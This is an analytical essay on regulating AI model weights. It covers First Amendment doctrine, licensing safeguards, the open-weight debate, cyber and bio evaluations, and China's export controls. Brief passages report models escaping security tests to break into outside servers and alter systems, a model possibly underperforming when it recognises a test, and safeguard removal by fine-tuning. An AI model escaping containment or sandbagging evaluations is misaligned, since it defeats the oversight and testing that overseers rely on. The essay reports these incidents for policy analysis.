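Courts presume that classic prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Courts are more likely to uphold a licensing system if officials must follow clear standards, decide quickly and defend their decisions in court.

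How strong the government's reasons must be depends on the kind of law. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and that the law restricts no more speech than that interest requires, and it usually loses. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a limit on the volume of concerts in a park. The government then needs only an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, almost any rational purpose is enough.

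A court could decide that weights are speech and still uphold limits on publishing them. According to Mark and Scher, the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Lawyers on both sides therefore rely on lower-court cases about other kinds of code.

### Encryption and DVD software

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules then required him to get a licence to share it, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or a paper describing the method. He won in a federal district court, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. It gave no opinion on object code, because it had no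 evidence of how people used it to express anything.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government settled and let Bernstein post his work, according to Rozenshtein (2024) in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The opinion binds no court, although people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech."

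*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned the same export rules. A law professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny but did not decide whether the export rules, which the government had already begun to relax, were valid.

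*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is a better guide to how courts would treat a law on weights, because the court decided whether the restriction was valid. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, in both source and object code, and film studios had obtained a court order against him under a federal copyright law. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, accepted that both forms of code could be speech when one programmer shared them with another. But it upheld the order because the law restricted the program for its ability to unlock DVDs, which the court held was not speech.

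### The hydrogen-bomb article

The best precedent for stopping a dangerous publication is the government's 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a political magazine that planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily prohibited publication. He thought the risk of helping another country build the bomb outweighed the harm of delaying the article. Unlike the judges in the Pentagon Papers case, he could also rely on a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons information.

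The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court reviewed the order and the precedent is weak. A government lawyer would still argue that if a judge could block an article, a judge could surely block model weights, which people run rather than read.

The same history helps a developer if comparable weights are already public. The order against *The Progressive* became useless once someone else had published the information. A court would likewise have good reason to ask what an American restraint could achieve if anyone could download an equally capable Chinese model.

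### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend State Department restrictions on those files while a lawsuit continued. The majority thought the possible harm to national security was too great and did not decide whether the files were speech. The case settled in 2018.

New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who were not licensed gun manufacturers. The company challenged the law, and on 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against the company. Judge Krause (2026) wrote in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment can apply to code but does not apply to "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. She compared such code to aeronautical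 charts, which contain information but which pilots rely on as tools.

Under her test, a court looks at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. The court did not apply the test to the gun files, because the company had not explained in its complaint what the files communicated. A lower court had given the company a chance to add those details, but the company declined.

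The test would probably work against most developers who want to publish weights, because people download weights mainly to run them, and a reader learns little from the numbers. A university group that published a small model to demonstrate a scientific finding would have a better claim. Any developer would have a stronger case if it presented evidence of what other people learn from its weights, instead of only asserting that code is speech.

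In August the company asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) presents the case as a conflict over when a court should consider what code does. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit treated source code as speech and considered its function only when choosing the level of scrutiny. In the Third Circuit, a publisher must show that its code is expressive before the First Amendment applies. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the Court had told New Jersey to answer by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it is weak evidence of whether the Court will take the case.

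### The argument that weights are speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, limits his argument to language models. He begins with their training data, which is speech because it is mostly text that people wrote to express ideas.

Paradis then argues that developers exercise editorial judgement when they select training text and decide how much influence each part should have. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that someone who presents a curated collection of other people's speech is engaging in expression, even if algorithms do the curating. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Chinese regulators review training data and answers to make sure that models express approved ideas, which is good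 evidence that a government can use control over models to control opinion.

Speech does not lose its protection when it is turned into numbers. Music on a CD is still speech, for example, even though nobody can read the pits on the disc. Paradis regards weights as another encoding, one that represents the training text and the developer's view of the world. If that is right, a law about the size or distribution of language models regulates speech itself and should face strict scrutiny.

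The comparison with a CD is the weakest part of the argument. A CD player reproduces the song musicians recorded, while a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody wrote or chose. Paradis accepts that a model is much more abstract than a recording, but he finds nothing in existing doctrine that makes this difference matter. He notes that instrumental music is fully protected although it has no literal meaning.

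Even if weights are speech, courts would not necessarily apply strict scrutiny. The court in *Corley* applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did. Paradis would distinguish that case because he treats algorithms as instructions and weights as data. Computer scientists make that distinction too, but governments worry about weights because of what a computer can do with them.

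### The argument that weights are a machine part

Rozenshtein argues that code is speech only when people use it to communicate with each other. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor. The best way to teach someone how a padlock works may be to hand them one, but that does not make padlocks speech. If it did, almost any object would have First Amendment protection.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that no human writes a model's weights and even an expert can't read them. Leading researchers needed months and a lot of computing to begin to interpret one medium-sized model. The weights therefore fail a test the Supreme Court uses for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intends to convey a particular message and that the audience is likely to understand it.

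Better interpretability tools could weaken the claim that nobody can read weights. Even then, the weights may not be a message, just as a cell is not a message though a biologist can learn a great deal from it.

The remaining premise is that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. A critic could reply that weights are scientific data, which free-speech law may protect even when the raw numbers mean nothing to a reader. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model rather than to describe the world. This is true of most users, but less true of researchers who download open-weight models to study them.

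He also concedes that the public may have a right to use AI models, because the government can't ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable. In 2024 he thought limits on weights would rarely affect this right, since most people used closed models or models that ran in the cloud. That argument is weaker for users who need a private copy, such as a newspaper that doesn't want to send confidential documents to another company.

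Restricting foreign models could also violate Americans' First Amendment right to receive information, even though a developer in China probably has no First Amendment rights itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on downloading Chinese weights would invite a similar challenge, especially if officials justified it by citing the political views in the models' answers.

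Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Engineers write those algorithms in programming languages such as Python and discuss them with each other, while weights are closer to object code. On this view, the government could restrict weights much more easily than the paper and source code that explain how the developer made them. Mark and Scher cite *Bernstein* for the comparison, but the Ninth Circuit left open in that case whether the First Amendment protects object code, and *Corley* allowed it some protection.

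Their conclusion is still the more likely one for a large commercial model. None of these cases left a binding appellate decision that struck down a limit on code because the code was speech, and in *Corley* the judges assumed the code was protected but still upheld the restriction.

### What a valid limit would have to target

The reason for a restriction may matter more than whether weights are speech. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule against models that criticise the government. Lawfare gives two less obvious examples: a regulator that rejects every safety certificate without reading it, and one that sets a standard nobody can meet. Either would restrict far more than safety requires.

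A rule about dangerous abilities is easier to defend, but how strictly a court reviews it could depend on the kind of danger. Officials who restrict a model because it can break into computers by itself are regulating what the software does, but if they restrict it because it gives good instructions for making a pathogen, they are judging the content of its answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that a model's output is speech, not conduct. Mark and Scher think a court might well treat tests for biological dangers as content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

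Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching legal skills and peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and the government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would similarly give violent groups resources they lack. But the precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because the Court was considering help that people deliberately gave to known groups. A developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone, including many people who will use them to defend against attacks.

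### Vagle's proposal and the *Freedman* safeguards

Vagle argued in October 2026 that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice, because the protections make a court less likely to suspend the system just when the government needs it. The protections would also help a developer when officials misjudge its model, even if courts later decide that weights are not speech.

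The usual model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the system gave the board too much power to delay. If the board refused a licence, the exhibitor had to bring the case to court, and nothing guaranteed a quick decision.

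The Court required three safeguards. The censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor must prove that the government may ban the film. The judge must decide promptly, and any restraint before that decision must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.

The Supreme Court has since relaxed these requirements for some licences that do not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit system for large events in parks without requiring the city to go to court. Officials had up to 28 days to decide and could refuse only for listed reasons. A court might treat a review of a model's hacking ability the same way, but Congress can't be sure it would.

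In *Bernstein*, a Ninth Circuit panel found that the export licensing rules for encryption failed this test because officials could delay some decisions indefinitely and applicants could not get ordinary court review. The court later withdrew that opinion, but today's export rules have much the same problems, with open-ended appeals and limited court review.

### A 30-day review of a planned release

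Suppose Congress requires developers to give the government 30 days' notice before publishing the weights of a model that may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks. A company submits its model on 1 June and plans to publish it on 1 July.

A law that only required the company to wait for approval would have the same flaw as Maryland's, because officials could stop the release by doing nothing and the company would have to sue. To comply with *Freedman*, Congress would give the agency until 1 July to allow publication or ask a federal court to block it. If the agency did neither, the company could publish.

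The statute would also have to define what makes a model too dangerous. A standard like "a risk to national security" would leave officials almost unlimited discretion. A better standard would name particular abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, and require the agency to publish its general method of testing for them.

In court, the agency would have to prove that the model met this standard. The company would not have to prove its model safe, which might be impossible for a general-purpose system. The agency would also need to show that publication would add materially to what attackers could already do. It could present test results and compare the model with open-weight models already in use. If some results were classified, the judge could examine them in private, but the company would need a lawyer with a security clearance to challenge them properly.

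Congress might give the court until 31 July to rule and require the weights to stay private until then, for a total delay of 60 days. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court after seizing allegedly obscene material, and gave the court 60 days to decide. The imagined review would give officials more than 14 days and the court fewer than 60. The government could reasonably argue that testing a frontier model is harder than examining a photograph, though a judge might still want officials to have less time.

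A two-month delay would be a serious burden when the best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Publishing a dangerous model by mistake could be much worse, because nobody can recall the copies. That difference justifies a short hold but not an indefinite one. During the hold, the company should be free to publish its research paper and criticise the agency, since the case for restricting either is much weaker.

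BIS could adopt the 30-day deadline by regulation, but only Congress could set a deadline for the court and remove the 2018 act's limits on review. The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for officials, but the developer would have to bring the court case. Anthropic's draft is closer to *Freedman* because the government would have to go to court first. The draft would also need a short mandatory wait for open-weight models, so that the developer could not publish the weights before the judge ruled.

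## The view that published weights should stay unrestricted

Many companies and researchers would oppose such a review even if the courts upheld it. They argue that open-weight models help far more people than they endanger, and that a restriction would mostly affect law-abiding users, since attackers would keep the copies they have or download another model. They usually want the government to leave publication alone unless it can show that a model would let people cause serious harm beyond what they can already cause. Few of them think a developer should publish a model no matter how dangerous it is.

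### What people gain from open weights

The most obvious benefit is a lower price. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can host an open-weight model, and that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, compares these models with Linux, an operating system that is free. Companies made their money from what they built on it, including Android and much of cloud computing.

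Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models. Stout replies that customers will keep paying for frontier models that are worth the extra money, and that if customers switch to open-weight models, that is ordinary competition. His answer works only if laboratories can recover their training costs in the few months before an open-weight model catches up.

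An organisation that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to anyone, so a hospital can keep patient records on site. A clinic with a poor internet connection can also still use the model. Tse and colleagues add that users can fine-tune open-weight models for languages and specialised work that commercial developers neglect.

Some safety research also requires the weights, because researchers studying how a model produces an answer have to examine its internal calculations, which hosted access does not reveal. This is a good argument for giving researchers the weights, but a weaker one for giving them to everybody. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* suggests that developers could limit riskier models to vetted researchers, and that outside audits can provide some of the same transparency.

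The June 2026 order showed the value of not depending on a supplier. Businesses that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost it for nearly three weeks, but nobody could have switched off a model they had already downloaded. The downloaded model might have been weaker, though. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* recommends that buyers consider GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, for jobs such as code review under human supervision, but not as a replacement for Anthropic's Mythos.

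Supporters also say that defenders against cyberattacks need open weights. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit group, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

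Stout also argues that $200-a-month subscriptions are too expensive a way to protect billions of devices, but that cheap local models could check those devices for phishing and suspicious activity. He is probably right, but models for this can be much smaller than Kimi K3, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would not restrict them.

### The industry letter and the safe-harbour proposal

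Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Meta were among the first to sign Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies against restrictions, published on 24 July 2026. It followed a report that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought the companies had good reason to worry after what happened to Fable 5.

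The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

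More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, though not Anthropic. Many of them would profit from wider use of open-weight models, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out the servers. This commercial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes the number of signatures weak evidence about safety.

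The letter's weakest point is its call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but a developer who has published a dangerous model's weights can't withdraw them once harm has been demonstrated.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, took a similar position in December. It argued that open-weight models benefit many industries, including by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

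Frontier laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. In October, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed requiring any laboratory that claims this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

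The schedule is meant to help software developers plan around American open-weight models. Companies now release these models irregularly, so developers often choose Chinese ones such as Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The proposal is more cautious than the industry letter because it includes an evaluation, but only laboratories that wanted antitrust protection would need one to publish their weights.

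### Marginal risk and the 2024 finding

The case for openness depends heavily on marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with a published model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and older open-weight models. A model adds little risk if it only repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine, but it may add a lot if it guides a novice through the steps where people usually fail, even if every fact in its answers is already public.

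Marginal risk also depends on who might misuse the model. Just Security points out that the Chinese government may already have powerful closed models, so an American open-weight model would add little to what it can do. A small group without such models may gain much more.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring. Little research was available at the time. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told the agency that no study had yet measured how much a model trained on material such as virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon.

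Under the monitoring approach, the government would collect information from developers, hosting platforms and independent auditors, run standard tests, and hire enough experts to respond if a model became too dangerous. NTIA acknowledged that this would be expensive and that companies might have to disclose confidential information. NTIA therefore supported openness only provisionally, and the government has since gathered some of the missing evidence.

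A rule that judges each release by its marginal risk can let the total risk build up. Imagine that a novice with a search engine has a 1% chance of carrying out some attack, and that each new open-weight model raises the chance by half a percentage point. If the government allows any release that adds less than one point, six models can pass and raise the chance to 4%. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up in this way, and report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

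A fair comparison also measures an open-weight model against what an attacker can actually get a closed model to do. The closed model may be more capable, but its public version may refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can close a suspicious account.

### Tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model was given 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and had to turn each into a working attack, with credit for partial progress.

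In the other test, the model had to attack a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model initial access to the network and let it work alone from there.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
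| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated attack was easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

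Supporters of openness can fairly say that closed models did much better on both tests. But the evaluators had switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The release may therefore have given more help than the table suggests to criminals whom a closed model would refuse.

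Other tests show open-weight models closer to the frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Defenders use those skills every day, so the same results support both sides. AISI's larger worry, according to The Decoder, is that defenders now have less time to prepare, because open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months.

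Open-weight models still struggle with harder attacks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 hacking challenges that the American developer gave to Beam, its first open-weight model, and to several others. The two best models solved 31. No model solved more than six of the 14 hard challenges, and only one solved the single expert challenge. Reflection AI thinks better supporting software could raise Beam's score significantly.

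NTIA's 2024 finding now looks out of date for cyberattacks. An open-weight model has completed a long attack in a test, although an easy one, and the next models will probably do better. This evidence justifies testing a model before anyone publishes its weights, but it doesn't prove that restrictions would do more good than harm.

### Tests of biological ability

The biological evidence is harder to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that no single biological test is as informative as the simulated network is for hacking. A model may also recognise that it is in a test and perform worse than it could.

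Reflection AI gave Beam and twelve other open-weight models 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The questions came from the biosecurity group SecureBio, which says a score of 31% beats the median expert answering questions in their own field. All thirteen models scored between 48% and 61%, and Beam came first.

Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as limited, its lowest concern, partly because other open-weight models had similar abilities, and four were within about a point of Beam on this test. This reasoning is consistent with marginal risk, but it shows the danger of using recent releases as the baseline. If thirteen developers all reason this way, none of them has to consider whether their models as a group have become too capable.

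Answering questions is also much easier than making a pathogen. To measure how much models help in practice, Reflection AI recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans against 14 indicators of success, but nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

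That conclusion is too strong for such a small trial. If a model seriously helped one novice in ten, a group of ten would contain no such person about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The Kimi user who scored 56 could be an outlier or could be one of the novices the model seriously helped. The trial also had no group that used only a search engine, so it can compare Beam with Kimi K3 but can't show how much either model helps beyond an internet search.

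### Current evidence on safeguards

Many open-weight models answer dangerous biological questions even before anyone tampers with them. In another of Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused about 65% of 398 high-risk requests, Meta's Muse Glimmer 77% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the other ten models refused more than 36%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that someone running it on their own hardware can get around its safeguards.

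Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have fine-tuned versions with their safeguards disabled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. An attacker may not need to collect training examples, since Tse and colleagues describe a method that gets the model to write them.

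Developers have tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer technique alters the weights of models that work with genetic sequences so that fine-tuning recovers less of their restricted knowledge of viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the technique as making this kind of attack less effective but still possible.

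### Whether restrictions would push use out of sight

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk instead of reducing it. He expects some users to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of what those users do.

Gomes is especially concerned about poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. Organisations elsewhere often have to choose between sending their data abroad and running a smaller open-weight model on ordinary servers. A broad restriction would take away the second option.

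As evidence that people evade restrictions, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples are relevant, but neither involves a restriction on weights, and many public AI tools run on their providers' servers, where the providers can still watch for misuse.

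A more basic problem with the argument is that people who download a model and run it privately are already out of sight, so restricting publication would not hide them any further. The argument is more convincing for organisations that now use open-weight models through a supervised cloud service and might move to an unsupervised one.

Gomes doesn't propose leaving frontier weights unrestricted either. He wants AI chips to contain tamper-resistant hardware that can verify how people use them, and he would tie the most capable models to verified copies to prevent unauthorised replication. A developer probably couldn't meet that condition and still let anyone download and share the weights.

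### Safety duties without a ban on open weights

MacCarthy opposes a ban on open weights but wants developers of open-weight models to meet the same safety duties as other developers. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed-weight model from Meta that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version. MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse Meta from testing the new model as carefully as the old one.

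A common objection is that safety requirements for open-weight models are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit group, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, though its answer would not necessarily work in a laboratory.

MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness, though their hosts can guard against it. A better reply is that testing helps a developer decide whether to publish at all. A developer making that decision should test a version with its refusals removed, because somebody will probably make one after the release.

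Tse and colleagues propose a voluntary version of MacCarthy's ban on models that fail safety reviews. Developers would publish low-risk models freely, release riskier ones in stages or only to approved users, and hold back those that cross a red line. They would also set stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The recommendations are harder to dismiss as an attack on openness because Z.AI, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, helped write them.

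This position would require a test that both sides trust. Most models would pass it, so most of the benefits of open weights would remain. The main drawback is that it would delay the developers of the most capable models.

### What evidence would move each side

A better biological trial would compare people using a new model with people using only a search engine, an older open-weight model, or a closed model with its normal safeguards. It would also include a version of the new model without refusals and need far more than ten people in each group. If the new model helped novices no more than the alternatives, advocates of restriction would have a much weaker case. If it helped even a small share of them complete the difficult steps, supporters of openness would have to explain why that was acceptable.

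*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends pairing such studies with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The thresholds should be set before the studies are run. Otherwise, after a trial like Reflection AI's, one side can point to the nine failures in ten and the other to the one dangerous success.

Records of real cyberattacks would be more useful than another simulation. Investigators could report whether criminals used an open-weight model and whether it let them do something they could not have done with a closed one. Evidence that defenders were using the same models to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them would favour openness. If hospitals and small businesses were falling further behind attackers, however, there would be a stronger case for restricting the most capable models, at least until those organisations had time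 to prepare.

Better safeguards could also change the argument. The Singapore Consensus gives priority to methods that permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and to testing whether someone can easily train it back in. If independent teams with the weights and a large computing budget repeatedly failed to restore the knowledge, developers could publish such models with much less risk.

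## How China, the European Union and Britain reach weights under their own laws

To regulate model weights, Chinese officials are extending existing trade controls to the most capable models, while the European Union passed a new statute, the AI Act. British ministers could apply an existing export act to weights but have not, and the government has promised a separate AI bill.

### China's Announcement No. 48

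On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a national catalogue of export controls. Companies may not export the catalogue's banned technologies, and they need a licence to export its restricted ones. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) based the proposal on the Foreign Trade Law and older regulations on technology imports and exports.

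Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets the commerce ministry write and revise China's export catalogue with other departments, as the ministry's spokesperson explained in CCTV News' *Ministry of Commerce Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026). Officials have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added technology for recommending content to users, which gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

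China therefore needed no new statute to control weights. Its courts also cannot strike down a statute as unconstitutional, so a developer there could not bring anything like the First Amendment challenge that an American licensing law would face.

A second set of controls, under the Export Control Law, covers items with both civilian and military uses. *AI Companies Going Abroad (Part 3)* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how these controls operate alongside the catalogue and partly overlap with it. The ministry could apply them to a model with clear military uses.

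The announcement has two parts, and only one is in force. The additions to the catalogue are a draft, which was open for public comment until 15 November. By early December there was no sign of a final version. One could take effect without warning, since the previous revision applied from the day it was published, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue* (2025).

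The part in force requires companies to register with the ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. This duty began on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that companies had started but not finished.

### Which models the draft would restrict

Rong (2026), in *No Getting Away: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, lists three tests for the core technology of large models. A model that meets any one of them would need a licence:

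- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first number, 10^26, matches the compute threshold in entry 4E091, the American control of January 2025. Chinese officials could easily read that rule, because a think tank under China's industry ministry published a Chinese translation of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), hoping government departments would find it useful. The officials may also have chosen 10^26 because other laws, such as California's, already use it.

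The weight-count test covers some models that the compute test would miss. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion weights but uses 100 billion of them for each token, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

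Rong names three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion weights: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten, so it would meet the third test if its weights were not already public.

A ranking keeps up with progress better than a fixed number does, but it makes the rule less predictable. The top ten models vary by benchmark, and a model could qualify on the day of its release and drop out three months later. A developer planning a foreign deal would want to know which ranking applies and on what date.

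The draft would also ban exports of models that companies train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service, and restrict exports of models trained on "important data". China's Data Security Law defines core data as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data is a broader and less sensitive category. According to *What Is China's "AI Ban" About?*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, these rules would apply to models of any size.

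Unlike the other tests, these data rules address the risk that a model will reveal sensitive records from its training data. A small model may do this even if it is useless for a cyberattack. The American proposals have no similar ban.

Other entries could affect general-purpose models. The ministries want to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and to restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. Many frontier models are good at finding vulnerabilities, so the restriction could cover them unless the final wording is limited to specialised tools.

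The draft also has tests for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. One covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and 90% success on the individual steps. Another covers agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. These percentages will depend on which tasks a developer uses for the test, unlike the number of weights in a model, which a developer can count exactly.

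### Publication, foreign servers and hosted access

The draft would treat a restricted model differently depending on how it leaves the country. Weights that are already public would be exempt. A developer would need a licence to publish the weights of a new restricted model, but the ministry says it would issue one automatically, so companies could export almost as soon as they file. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also reports the exemption and the automatic licences.

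The automatic licence is still more than American export law requires. The ministry would hear about a release before the weights were public, and it could later review some applications more carefully. The final catalogue will need to specify by when a model must have been public to qualify for the exemption. Otherwise a developer might publish first and then argue that the technology was outside the controls.

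The automatic licence probably would not help a developer that trained its model on core data. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in the government's consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but will not be able to export banned ones.

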